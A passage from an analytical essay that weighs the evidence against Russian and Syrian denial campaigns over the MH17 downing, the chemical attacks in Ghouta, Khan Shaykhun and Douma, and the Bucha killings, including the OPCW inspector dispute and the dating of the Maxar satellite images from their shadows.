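The conclusion is still credible because much of the evidence did not originate with the JIT. The Safety Board ran a separate technical inquiry into the wreckage. Residents had photographed and filmed the launcher on the road and posted the results. In November 2014 Bellingcat, a group that does open-source investigation (establishing facts from publicly available material such as posted videos, satellite images and maps), used such pictures to trace the launcher to the 53rd brigade, three and a half years before the JIT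 named it. Its main method was geolocation, finding where a picture was taken by matching what it shows to maps and satellite images, and readers could repeat each step. A forger would have had to plant consistent pictures along a route through two countries, some of them weeks before the crash. Pulatov's lawyers could also challenge the prosecution's evidence in open court, and his acquittal is some sign that the judges considered the case against each man separately.

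A refusal to answer is weak evidence of guilt, as the Iraqi cases showed, and the European Court of Human Rights drew a narrower inference from Russia's silence. It relied on other evidence to establish where the launcher came from. It used the silence only to conclude that the crew had taken no other steps to check what they were shooting at, which only Russia could have disproved.

Some of Russia's refusals were circular. In 2018 Dutch prosecutors asked for information on four Russians whom the press had linked to the crash. Russia replied that the men were "not involved in the MH17 disaster" and that giving details about them would therefore break Russian law. One of them, Sergey Dubinsky, was among the three men the court in The Hague later convicted. An examining magistrate then asked to question the commander of the 53rd brigade, and Russia declined on grounds of military secrecy. Russia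 nevertheless told the Strasbourg court that it had executed 28 of 29 Dutch requests. It may have counted refusals as executed requests, in which case the two sides may be describing the same replies differently.

### Russia's position and its appeal

Russia denies any part in the crash and rejects the rulings. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said of the Strasbourg judgment, "we consider it void", according to the news report *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*. Russia had left the Convention in September 2022, but the court still had authority over events before that date. The Russian government argued its case in writing and at a hearing in January 2022, where it said it had done its utmost to help investigations that turned out not to be "proper". It took no part in the later stage that led to the judgment.

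On 18 September 2025, Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. It challenged the decision "on all grounds", from jurisdiction to the factual findings, AP (2025) reported. This is the first case Russia has brought to the court.

One of Russia's main arguments does not depend on who shot down MH17. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) explains that the article preserves states' "freedom of action" in case of war. Russia therefore argues that the convention does not cover military action in an armed conflict, and that the ICAO Council had no power to hear the case. Pezzano, an Argentine scholar of international law, answers that a state should not escape its duties through a war it began. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has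 ruled that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Denying responsibility while also arguing that the treaty does not apply in war is different from Russia's conflicting claims about a jet and a missile, though the two may sound alike to a layman. Lawyers for any government plead in the alternative, and they make each argument openly before judges who will rule on it, with the other side free to reply. An argument about jurisdiction also does not depend on anyone believing something false about the crash.

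In June 2026 Maxim Musikhin, the Russian Foreign Ministry's legal director, said that Russia still had to file its written case and that the Netherlands and Australia would then reply, followed by a lengthy oral stage, according to *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости). On 5 November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia was contesting the ICAO decision on nine grounds, that the case had reached the merits and that the decision was meanwhile, in her description, "frozen". The ICJ had not ruled by then.

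Zakharova also said that Russia's aim in the case is to expose the bad faith and bias of the investigators and courts that blamed it and ignored Ukraine's role (*Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, state news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime), 2026). The probability model predicts that Russia would tie the investigators and courts together in this way. The ministry also says that the council refused for political reasons to hold the full independent investigation Russia proposed, and took the JIT's results on trust. A new inquiry might have been worthwhile if Russia had offered it the crew lists, the commander's testimony and the original satellite images.

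### Who spread the accounts, and who believed them

Twitter data give a partial picture of how many people heard the Russian versions of events in the first days, a question the investigators and judges did not need to answer. In 2018 Twitter published a record of tweets by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran large numbers of fake accounts and is often called a troll farm. Two Dutch journalists, Robert van der Noordaa and Coen van de Ven, searched it for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* (2019) and found a burst of tweets in the first days after the crash, many of them blaming Ukraine. The accounts pushed three Russian hashtags, which translate as "Kyiv shot down the Boeing", "Kyiv's provocation" and "Kyiv, tell the truth".

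The operation's speed matters more than its volume, because it was at work before any investigator had reached a conclusion and before the ministry's press conference on 21 July. This suggests that its managers wanted Ukraine blamed whatever the facts turned out to be, but it doesn't show whether they knew who had fired. The number of tweets doesn't measure how many people read them, since fake accounts can spend much of their time repeating one another. Most of the tweets were in Russian, so the main target was probably not the Dutch or American public.

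Golovchenko, Hartmann and Adler-Nissen (2018), in *State, Media and Civil Society in the Information Warfare over Ukraine*, analysed tweets about the crash and sorted users into types, such as state bodies, media and ordinary citizens. Users retweeted citizens more than any other group. Citizens were also the most active spreaders of both false accounts and attempts to correct them. The researchers conclude that describing the information war as run by states leaves out the citizens who do most of the spreading.

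The two findings are more compatible than they seem. A ministry can invent the Su-25 story and leave enthusiasts to spread it, which takes no effort from the ministry and makes it look as if many people discovered the story separately. Retweet counts show who passed on a claim but not where that person first saw it. They also depend on telling citizens from impostors, which is hard because troll farms design their accounts to look like citizens' accounts. People also share claims to mock them or to show friends what the other side is saying.

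The best evidence of what people believed about the crash is a survey from December 2014, which the political geographers Gerard Toal and John O'Loughlin reported in *Why Did MH17 Crash?* (2018). Interviewers asked people who was to blame. They worked in south-eastern Ukraine, in Crimea, which Russia had annexed that spring, and in Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria, three breakaway territories that depend on Russia. People who relied on Russian television channels were much more likely to blame Ukraine than people who watched Ukrainian ones.

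The broadcasts probably explain some of this link, but people also choose their channels. Someone in Kharkiv who already distrusted the government in Kyiv had reason to watch Russian news and, separately, to blame Kyiv for the crash. A single survey can't separate the effect of that distrust from the effect of the broadcasts, even after adjusting for age, language and politics. People in Crimea had less choice because the new authorities had taken Ukrainian channels off the air in March. The link to television there therefore depends less on viewers' preferences, but people under a new occupation may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

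The survey also measured whom people blamed, although a doubt campaign aims to leave people unsure. Respondents who blamed Ukraine had accepted Russia's conclusion, which is the aim of ordinary propaganda. Those who said it was hard to know might have been left unsure by five contradictory stories, or might never have followed the news. To tell these apart, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after they heard the stories, or compare towns that differed only in whether a Russian transmitter reached them.

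## Chemical attacks in Syria: the dispute over Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma

Russia's accounts of MH17 failed in court partly because investigators had the authority to say who supplied the missile. The inspectors who examined chemical attacks in Syria often lacked the authority to say who was responsible, and Russia worked to keep them from getting it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. In 2014 it formed a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria to establish whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to determine who carried out an attack. Finding nerve agent in soil does not show who put it there. To establish that, investigators also need to know what kind of munition carried the chemical, where it came from and who had the means to deliver it. When no one has the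 authority to investigate responsibility, a government can accept that an attack happened, blame its enemies and point out that the inspectors have not contradicted it.

### Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, the rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. A UN team collected "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin into three districts (OPCW, 2023), but it had no mandate to say who fired them. Later bodies could identify perpetrators, but only for attacks the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. The mission did not exist in 2013, so the deadliest chemical attack of the war fell outside their remit.

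In a *New York Times* article that September, Putin accepted that poison gas had been used but said there was every reason to believe the opposition had used it, hoping to draw in foreign powers. The probability model predicts that a state will blame someone else once an event is too well documented to deny. Syria then agreed to join the convention and hand over its stockpile, under Russian and American pressure and to avert US air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

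Sarin killed more than eighty people in the northern town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The UN Security Council, with Russia's vote, had created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015. Run by the UN and the OPCW, it could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said that a Syrian aircraft had bombed a rebel workshop where chemical weapons were stored. President Bashar al-Assad told the news agency AFP that the whole story was a fabrication. The two accounts contradicted each other, because Russia's implied that people had died of gas.

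In October 2017 the joint investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. They had studied the crater and compared the chemistry of the sarin with material from the government's old stockpile. They also reported that hospital records showed dozens of patients admitted before the attack could have affected them. They could not tell whether this pointed to staging or to poor record-keeping in the chaos, but judged that it did not outweigh the other evidence.

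Russia had first vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate on 24 October, two days before that report, and its two further vetoes in November ended the body. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*, an article scathing about Assad's defenders, Russia argued that the investigators had become a tool against the Syrian government. But they had also blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. Analysts whom the OPCW consulted saw a possible link between the end of the investigations and a rise in reported chemical attacks in early 2018, though a major government offensive began at the same time and could alone explain the rise.

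### Douma: the attack and the staging claim

That offensive aimed to retake eastern Ghouta, which the government had besieged for five years. By late March 2018 only the town of Douma held out, under the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam. Its talks with Russian mediators broke down on 6 April, and observers logged 28 helicopter take-offs from the nearby Dumayr airbase that day. On the evening of 7 April a yellow gas cylinder came to rest on the roof of an apartment block where 43 people died. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building, which was empty. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning.

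Russian officers visited the apartment block on 9 April, and Russia's military said it had found no sign of chemical weapons or of anyone affected by them. Russia and Syria later argued that rebels and the White Helmets had staged the attack with Western support. The White Helmets, formally Syria Civil Defence, are volunteers who rescued people from bombed buildings in rebel areas and filmed much of what they found. Western governments helped fund them, which gave the accusation a factual starting point.

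The claim had many versions. In some, actors had played the victims in hospital videos. In others, rebels had killed people elsewhere and carried the bodies in, or had laid the cylinders beside existing shell holes and splashed bleach around. Russia's first statement is hard to reconcile with the versions that involve real corpses. Syria also asked inspectors to visit a warehouse where it suspected rebels of making chemical weapons. The inspectors found ingredients for explosives there but no sign of chemical warfare agents.

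Russia and Syria's more substantial argument was that gas would have been militarily pointless for an army that was already winning. Yet Jaysh al-Islam had been refusing to surrender, and people familiar with the negotiations told OPCW investigators that the pressure on civilians after the gas attack, along with a warning of heavier shelling, played a key part in its leaders' decision to give in. Motive doesn't settle the dispute, because the rebels had a possible one too. An atrocity might bring Western intervention, and the United States, Britain and France did bomb Syrian sites on 14 April.

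OPCW inspectors reached the apartment block on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, and the other building four days later. Russia and Syria blamed the delay on security, a claim that had some basis because a UN security team sent ahead had come under fire. Chlorine gas reacts away within hours, so even a quick visit might have missed it, but the delay also gave people time to bury the bodies and disturb the scene. Russian military police controlled the sites when the inspectors arrived. The rebels had already left, so it is hard to explain how they could have tampered with the sites in the days before the visit.

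On 26 April, while the inspectors were still working in Douma, Russia and Syria presented a group of residents at a press conference in The Hague. The group included hospital staff and an eleven-year-old boy seen being doused with water in a widely shared video. The residents said there had been no chemical attack. Britain, France and the United States stayed away and called the event a stunt.

Some of these witnesses may have accurately described what they saw. More than a hundred people came to the hospital that night, most with mild symptoms, and a toxicologist who later advised the OPCW thought some of them could have been suffering from the effects of dust thrown up by air strikes. A nurse who saw only those patients might sincerely doubt that there had been any gas. But her testimony would be little evidence of what killed the 43 people in a building 200 metres away.

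### A new team without the Security Council

The joint investigation had ended and Russia could veto any successor in the Security Council, so governments that wanted blame assigned turned to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the convention's members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

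The team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or formally declare a state in breach of the convention. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is lower than a criminal court's.

Russia attacked the team's work on Douma before there were any findings. In January 2022 the OPCW asked Russia for concrete information about the origin of the weapons. Russia replied in February that OPCW members had exceeded their powers in the 2018 decision, so it had no duty to help. Syria did not answer a similar request. When the team reported eleven months after Russia's reply, both governments already had a reason to reject its report, whatever it found.

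### What the dissenting inspectors argued

The Fact-Finding Mission published its final report on Douma on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used, and thought it "possible" that the two cylinders were the source. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019) notes that some parties had alleged the use of a nerve agent, but the mission found no evidence of one.

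Two OPCW inspectors had already objected internally. Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft, complained by email in June 2018 that a shortened version misrepresented the facts. According to the email, as reproduced in Closer Look On Syria's *Leaked OPCW email*, the samples showed contact with some chemical containing reactive chlorine, which could have been chlorine gas but also household bleach. But the shortened draft said that chlorine or a similar chemical had probably come from the cylinders. Whelan also objected that it called the traces "high" when most were a few parts per billion, and that it left out a discussion of why the victims' symptoms did not seem to match chlorine. He asked to attach his differing observations if the draft went out unchanged.

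This is ordinary scientific dissent, and some of it led to changes. In the interim report it published that July, the OPCW dropped the statement about the cylinders and said that work on the chlorinated compounds was continuing. OPCW investigators later reported that Whelan had agreed to this version in writing.

The other inspector, Ian Henderson, had visited Douma in support of the mission. In an engineering assessment dated 27 February 2019, he concluded that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. He thought the rooftop crater looked more like one made by an explosive shell, and that the other cylinder could not have passed through the ceiling with so little damage. The rebels had no aircraft, so his conclusion, if correct, would have pointed away from the government.

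The mission's final report did not mention his assessment, which appeared on 13 May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of mostly British academics. WikiLeaks released Whelan's email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). According to another document WikiLeaks released, toxicologists at a meeting in June 2018 saw no link between the victims' symptoms and chlorine. Nobody took minutes, and Whelan wrote the account about two months later from memory and notes, according to New Lines Magazine. That makes it a weaker record, but doesn't show that he misreported the toxicologists.

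### How the OPCW replied

The OPCW investigated the leaks and published its findings in February 2020. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which refers to the men as Inspectors A and B, Henderson was never a member of the mission and had not seen all of its evidence. Against instructions, he had engaged university professors to help him and given them a drive of highly confidential files. Whelan had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for fieldwork. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which did not establish who had sent Henderson's paper to the website.

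Most of this concerns the inspectors' standing and conduct, and breaking confidentiality rules does not make an inspector wrong about a crater. The point about missing evidence matters more, because an assessment made without the witness interviews and laboratory results could easily be wrong. The OPCW could also cite three independent engineering studies the mission had commissioned, all of which contradicted Henderson.

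Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) examined Henderson's engineering analysis. His simulations assumed that the cylinders fell from at least 500 metres, but his own paper acknowledged that a slower impact, which a lower drop would produce, could match the damage on the roof. He tested whether the damage fitted a fall but made little effort to test how well it fitted his other explanation, that people had carried two heavy cylinders upstairs during a bombardment. In terms of the probability model, he estimated only one half of a likelihood ratio. Bellingcat had no measurement of the helicopter's altitude either, and it had a position to defend. Its *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018), published four days after the attack, had drawn attention to spotters' reports of two helicopters flying from Dumayr towards the town.

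The dissenters' supporters made a reasonable request for a hearing. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, written by academic critics, records that the OPCW's Executive Council voted down a proposal for all members of the mission to give a briefing. Courage Foundation's *Statement of Concern* adds that Security Council members prevented José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, from speaking to them. Bustani argued that an organisation confident of its investigation should have no difficulty answering its inspectors. Governments that refused to hear the inspectors at the OPCW left Russia free to offer them a platform elsewhere.

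### The campaign that used the leaks

Russia disputed the OPCW's findings on Douma at an informal meeting of Security Council members in New York on 20 January 2020. *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020) reports that Russia's OPCW ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, said someone had staged the cylinders as a provocation. Henderson took part and suggested that there might have been no chemical attack at all. This went well beyond his engineering paper on how two cylinders reached their positions. The United States objected that Russia was misusing the Council to damage the OPCW. Jean Pascal Zanders, a veteran researcher on chemical weapons, thought Russia had chosen New York because diplomats there knew less about the investigation than delegates in The Hague and would be easier to influence.

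Russia may have had Henderson's arguments before the public did. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before his paper appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a critique of the final report. Bellingcat found parts of the critique remarkably similar to Henderson's paper. The resemblance is only suggestive, because engineers who look at the same photographs can raise the same objections independently. However, the OPCW's director-general said that the paper might have leaked as early as March.

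The dissenting inspectors and the campaign claiming the attack was staged treated evidence differently. Whelan asked colleagues to soften a sentence that went further than the data supported. Before any inspector reached Douma, Russia had declared that there was no chemical attack, and it did not change its position as results came in. The leaked papers also fall far short of showing that the attack was staged. Even if Henderson had been right about the cylinders, the 43 bodies would still have needed an explanation. Paul McKeigue, an Edinburgh professor and member of the Working Group, speculated that rebels had murdered captives in a gas chamber and planted their bodies in the building. New Lines Magazine notes that he offered no evidence for this.

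Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) reports that the Working Group also claimed France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW. Such an accusation makes laboratories, witnesses and inspectors look like a single suspect source, so the probability model predicts it.

### What the 2023 report answered

The Investigation and Identification Team published its report on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr, under the control of the elite Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The rooftop cylinder broke open and released its chlorine at once, while the other leaked slowly. The team identified four alleged perpetrators but did not publish their names.

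Laboratory findings answer Whelan's main objection, that bleach rather than chlorine gas could explain the samples. Both attach chlorine atoms to phenols, ring-shaped molecules found in concrete, wood and fabric, and each added atom makes the next harder to attach. Bleach can add three, but chemists have never documented it adding a fourth to the resulting compound, a step that takes chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder. Someone outside the OPCW had collected that piece the day after the attack, and the OPCW team had to reconstruct who had held it since. But laboratories also found the compound in a pillow cover and paint that OPCW inspectors had taken from the other building.

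Some wood pesticides contain the same compound as an impurity, but the team ruled them out because their main ingredient was missing from the samples. Pine and other conifer wood from both buildings also contained a pair of compounds that only chlorine gas can produce together. To fake the pair, a forger would have had to apply bleach and hydrochloric acid separately, rinsing thoroughly in between, to the pieces of wood that inspectors would later happen to sample. In April 2018 scientists had not yet published that chlorine leaves this signature. The OPCW's own investigation made it known. In the probability model, this puts f, the chance of a successful fake, close to zero.

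The team relied on which compounds were present and where, so it did not have to dispute that the traces were tiny. A laboratory exposed the wood samples to chlorine again to see how much unreacted material remained. Levels of one marker rose a hundredfold in the least exposed pieces but only about fivefold in the most heavily exposed, which had therefore already reacted with much more gas. The most heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, where chlorine collects because it is heavier than air.

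The evidence from symptoms is less conclusive. No laboratory test can show that a person inhaled chlorine, and the team accepted that none of the symptoms was unique to it. A toxicologist new to the case reviewed anonymised accounts and data from 55 people and judged them consistent with a sudden, very high dose. Two independent computer models of the gas showed that escape from the third floor was almost certainly impossible after about twenty seconds, and from the second floor after about a minute, which explains why so many died. Many residents had probably climbed towards the source, following the usual advice to move upwards because chlorine sinks. The toxicologists of 2018 had judged from photographs and videos, without this reconstruction. Their doubts still show that a picture of a victim can establish little by itself.

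Henderson's calculation showed that the rooftop cylinder had probably not fallen from 500 metres or more. The team's experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, two outside institutions ran drop trials, and the results were more consistent with a lower release. New Lines Magazine explains that the bedroom cylinder was longer than the hole in the ceiling only if its thin fins were counted, and then by about a centimetre and a half, and that the fins bent on impact. To place the cylinders by hand, people would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings, under heavy shelling and without a neighbour noticing.

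The report has weaknesses that a sceptic can fairly raise. The team belongs to the organisation whose integrity the dissenters questioned, although it used a third laboratory and experts who had not worked on Douma before. Syria refused the team access to the sites, and the team could not examine the cylinders either. Syria had promised to keep them secure, then told the OPCW in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them a month earlier. That may be true, but Syria had said it was keeping the cylinders for an investigation, and it never shared the results.

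### The White Helmets and the accounts that attacked them

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, tried to measure the online side of the campaign, and the advocacy group The Syria Campaign published the results in 2022 in *Deadly Disinformation*. The institute identified 28 people, outlets and organisations that had spread falsehoods about the war and collected their tweets from 2015 to 2021. It classed about 47,000 tweets as disinformation, of which 19,000 were original posts, and users retweeted these more than 671,000 times. The tweets repeatedly denied chemical attacks, and the White Helmets were a main target.

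The figures describe a group that the analysts chose because it spread falsehoods, so they can't show how common such claims were among everyone who discussed Syria. Retweets don't measure belief, as the MH17 data also showed. Some accounts belonged to people who plainly believed what they posted, and support from Russian officials does not prove that Russia directed them. The publisher had also campaigned for the White Helmets, which is a reason to look closely at how its analysts distinguished falsehoods from unwelcome opinions.

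*Deadly Disinformation* argues that the accusations endangered rescuers by making them look like legitimate targets. That is plausible but hard to test, because Syrian aircraft were striking rescue workers in any case. The harm to witnesses is better documented. OPCW investigators received reliable indications that medical staff and first responders who knew about the Douma attack had faced threats and coercion. Other witnesses had destroyed evidence or left it behind because they feared searches and reprisals on their way out of the town, which reduced the evidence available to investigators.

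### What access since Assad's fall has added

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Syria's new government let inspectors back in. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that these weapons were previously undeclared. It comes from the Syrian state news agency, which carried the old government's statements under Assad. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021. In November its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

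The bombs are strong evidence that Assad's government lied when it said it had declared its whole arsenal. They aren't direct evidence about the Douma attack, where the weapon was an industrial gas cylinder. Flight records or a helicopter crew's testimony would be more useful there.

In January 2025 AFP reported that hospital medics from Douma who had publicly denied the chemical attack in 2018 now said Assad's security services had pressured them into the denial. They spoke under a government led by Assad's former enemies, which would welcome that account, so their new testimony is not free of pressure either. But it agrees with what OPCW investigators recorded two years earlier, while Assad was still in power.

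## Bucha: the claim of staging and the satellite evidence

Inspectors in Douma waited two weeks to reach a site that Russian military police controlled. Journalists reached Bucha, a town of about 40,000 people just north-west of Kyiv, within three days of the Russian withdrawal, and commercial satellites had photographed its streets during the occupation. People could immediately start testing Russia's claim that Ukraine had staged the killings, mostly with material on the open internet.

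### The occupation and the first pictures

Russian forces controlled all of Bucha from 5 March 2022 until they left on 30 March, according to *Killings of Civilians* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Ukrainian officials gave conflicting accounts of the next two days. In a cheerful video, the mayor, Anatoliy Fedoruk, named 31 March as the day of liberation. The regional administration said on 31 March that Russia still held the town, and on the morning of 1 April the secretary of the town council said that it "remains under occupation". EDMO's *Fact-checking Russian disinformation about Bucha’s massacre, part 2* says the mayor probably spoke too early.

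Russian accounts conflicted too. Bellingcat's *Russia’s Bucha ‘Facts’ Versus the Evidence* (2022) notes that on the morning of 1 April the military television channel Zvezda reported that Russian marines were still clearing settlements in the area. That evening a video of bodies along Yablunska Street appeared on Telegram. A team from the news agency AFP saw at least 22 bodies in civilian clothes the next day, according to *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim*.

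### The Russian claims

On 3 April Russia's defence ministry reposted an item from WarOnFakes, a Telegram channel that presents itself as a fact-checking service, calling the massacre a coordinated media campaign. A few hours later the ministry issued a similar statement, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The ministry said that "not a single local resident" had suffered violence under Russian control. It also said that its troops had left on 30 March and that the pictures had emerged only four days later, which would have given Ukraine time to arrange the scene. But the Telegram video dates from 1 April, two days after the ministry said its troops had left.

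Russian officials drew their best argument from the mayor's video. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, reasonably pointed out that Fedoruk had not mentioned any bodies in it. But Fedoruk had talked about bodies while the Russians were still in Bucha. *Amid horror in Bucha, Russia relies on propaganda and disinformation* (Seitz and Lajka, 2022) quotes an interview he gave the Associated Press on 7 March, in which he said that constant shelling stopped people from collecting the dead and that dogs were pulling at the bodies. On 28 March he accused Russian troops of killings and rapes in Bucha. These statements don't show who killed the people on Yablunska Street, but they make a staged scene much less likely, because a forger would have needed the mayor's help more than three weeks before the Russians left.

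The ministry also claimed that the corpses moved. In a video filmed from a passing car, one body seems to raise a hand and another seems to sit up in the wing mirror. Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, joked that next time the Ukrainians would "find better actors". For its *Fact check* (2022), the German broadcaster DW asked Dirk Labudde, a professor of digital forensics, to examine the video frame by frame. The "hand" was something on the windscreen, which DW identified as a raindrop. The other body seemed to sit up because the curved mirror distorted everything it reflected, including the buildings. Bellingcat noticed that the version in circulation had been trimmed and left out the moments before and after the drop crossed the body, which would have explained the apparent hand movement.

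Some bodies had changed position between photographs. *How 'War on Fakes' uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda* (Romero, 2022), written for the American fact-checker PolitiFact, explains that Ukrainian soldiers had moved them off the road in case the Russians had mined the bodies, and that the authorities were collecting the dead for burial. WarOnFakes presented the differences as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

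Other versions contradicted these. The European Commission's *The Bucha massacre* (2023) collects claims from pro-Kremlin media that the dead were actors, that they were pro-Russian residents whom Ukrainian troops had shot, and that Ukrainians had brought the bodies from a forest near Irpin. The Commission is hardly neutral about Russia, but the conflict is also clear from a Russian article. Mihayloff (2022), in *Maxar Bucha massacre satellite photos*, written for the website Pravda.ru, accepted that dead people were lying on Yablunska Street and blamed Ukrainian shelling for many of the deaths. If he was right, the ministry was wrong to claim that the bodies were actors.

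### How WarOnFakes imitated a fact-checker

The Telegram channel WarOnFakes appeared in the last week of February 2022, as the invasion began. Its operators wrote "We don't do politics" on their English website, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). By 7 March the channel had more than 625,000 subscribers, and its operators later ran websites in six languages.

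DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) describes how years of warnings about Western information warfare have prepared Russians to distrust foreign news, and how a supposedly independent group then publishes items that look like fact-checks, with marked-up satellite images and a red "Fake" stamp. State television, ministries and embassies pass these on and cite the group as an outside authority, so the government's position appears to be a neutral expert's conclusion.

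Some of the items are true or partly true, some are false rebuttals of real news, and some expose fakes that no Ukrainian ever spread. Another Telegram channel, Antifake Osnova, used a video of a mannequin in a post about staging at Bucha, but the video came from a Russian actor preparing for a film. In the probability model, a daily supply of exposed fakes raises f, the chance an audience assigns to a successful fake, and the accurate items make the rest more believable.

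Romero reviewed more than 380 of the site's English articles from March to July 2022. Twenty-one were about Bucha, and five of those were published on one day. Over the same months, the Telegram channels of the defence and foreign ministries shared 29 of the site's stories. Strick (2022) found that Russian diplomats in Australia, New Zealand, Montenegro and Cape Town posted its Bucha material, in *Disinformation & Denial*, an investigation for the Centre for Information Resilience, which verifies footage of the war.

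DFRLab suspected government involvement in waronfakes.com in 2022 but could not prove that the site belonged to a wider state strategy. In 2023, TIME reported that Logically, a British technology company, had identified the man behind it as Timofey Vasiliev, a former journalist who had worked with organisations tied to the Kremlin. In September 2024, American authorities seized 32 internet domains, and CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* lists waronfakes.com among them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign* cites an FBI affidavit alleging that three Russian companies ran the campaigns that used these domains, under the direction of the Russian presidential administration.

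### Dating the satellite image

On 4 April *The New York Times* published the analysis that did most damage to the Russian account. The Star-Advertiser also ran it, as *Satellite images show bodies lay in Bucha for weeks despite Russian claims* (2022). The analysis compared a video from Yablunska Street with images from the American satellite company Maxar. Dark objects the size of a human body had appeared on the street between 9 and 11 March and stayed for more than three weeks, in exactly the same places as the bodies in the video. At least eleven of the bodies had been there since 11 March. The satellite images show only dark shapes, so the analysis depends on matching them to the footage from the ground.

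Defenders of the Russian account therefore disputed the dates of the satellite pictures, especially one that Maxar dated 19 March. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told Sky News on 7 April that Maxar had a "close relationship with the Pentagon" and that its images bore no dates. WarOnFakes, relying on the Telegram channel Rybar, said that the shadows did not fit and that Maxar's own catalogue had no image from 19 March. Mihayloff and the Turkish outlet Aydınlık said the picture dated from 1 April, after the Russians had left.

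Shadows can be used to check a picture's date because astronomers can calculate the sun's position for any place and minute. A shadow points directly away from the sun, so anyone who can line up the picture with a map can measure the sun's direction. Strick followed these steps.

1. A reseller of satellite images, Apollo Mapping, lists the time of the picture as 09:08:31 UTC.
2. Ukraine was two hours ahead of UTC until the clocks changed on 27 March, so the local time in Bucha was 11:08.
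3. He laid the picture over Google Earth and traced a shadow back towards the sun. The sun stood at 161 degrees, measured clockwise from north, which is roughly south-south-east.
4. A solar calculator gives 161 degrees for Bucha at 11:08 local time on 19 March.

The critics had looked for the shadows of 09:00 local time, apparently because they mistook the UTC hour for Ukrainian time. At 09:00 in Bucha the sun stood at about 126 degrees, in the south-east. That was 35 degrees from its position when the picture was taken, and the sun was also lower, so every shadow would have been about 60 per cent longer. The mismatch they reported was real, but it came from using the wrong hour, a mistake people often make honestly.

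Strick treats the match as confirmation of both the time and the date, but the direction of the sun establishes only the time. At 09:08 UTC on 1 April the sun over Bucha was also at about 161 degrees. Myth Detector, a fact-checking site that rebutted the Aydınlık article, relies on the same measurement, which doesn't establish the date there either.

Shadow lengths support Maxar's date of 19 March over the critics' date of 1 April, because shadows shorten as the sun climbs higher each day in spring. *Calculation of ratio between shadow lengths*, a blog post, compares the shadow of one power pole in Maxar's pictures of 28 February and 19 March. The shadow was 270 pixels long in the earlier picture and 206 in the later one, a ratio of 0.76. A pole six metres high would have cast a shadow of 10.2 metres on 28 February, 7.7 metres on 19 March and 6.4 metres on 1 April. The expected ratio is therefore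 0.75 if the later picture was taken on 19 March and 0.63 if it was taken on 1 April. This is an amateur's measurement of a single pole, but a shadow from 1 April would have been about 170 pixels long, and a careful person is unlikely to misjudge it by 36 pixels.

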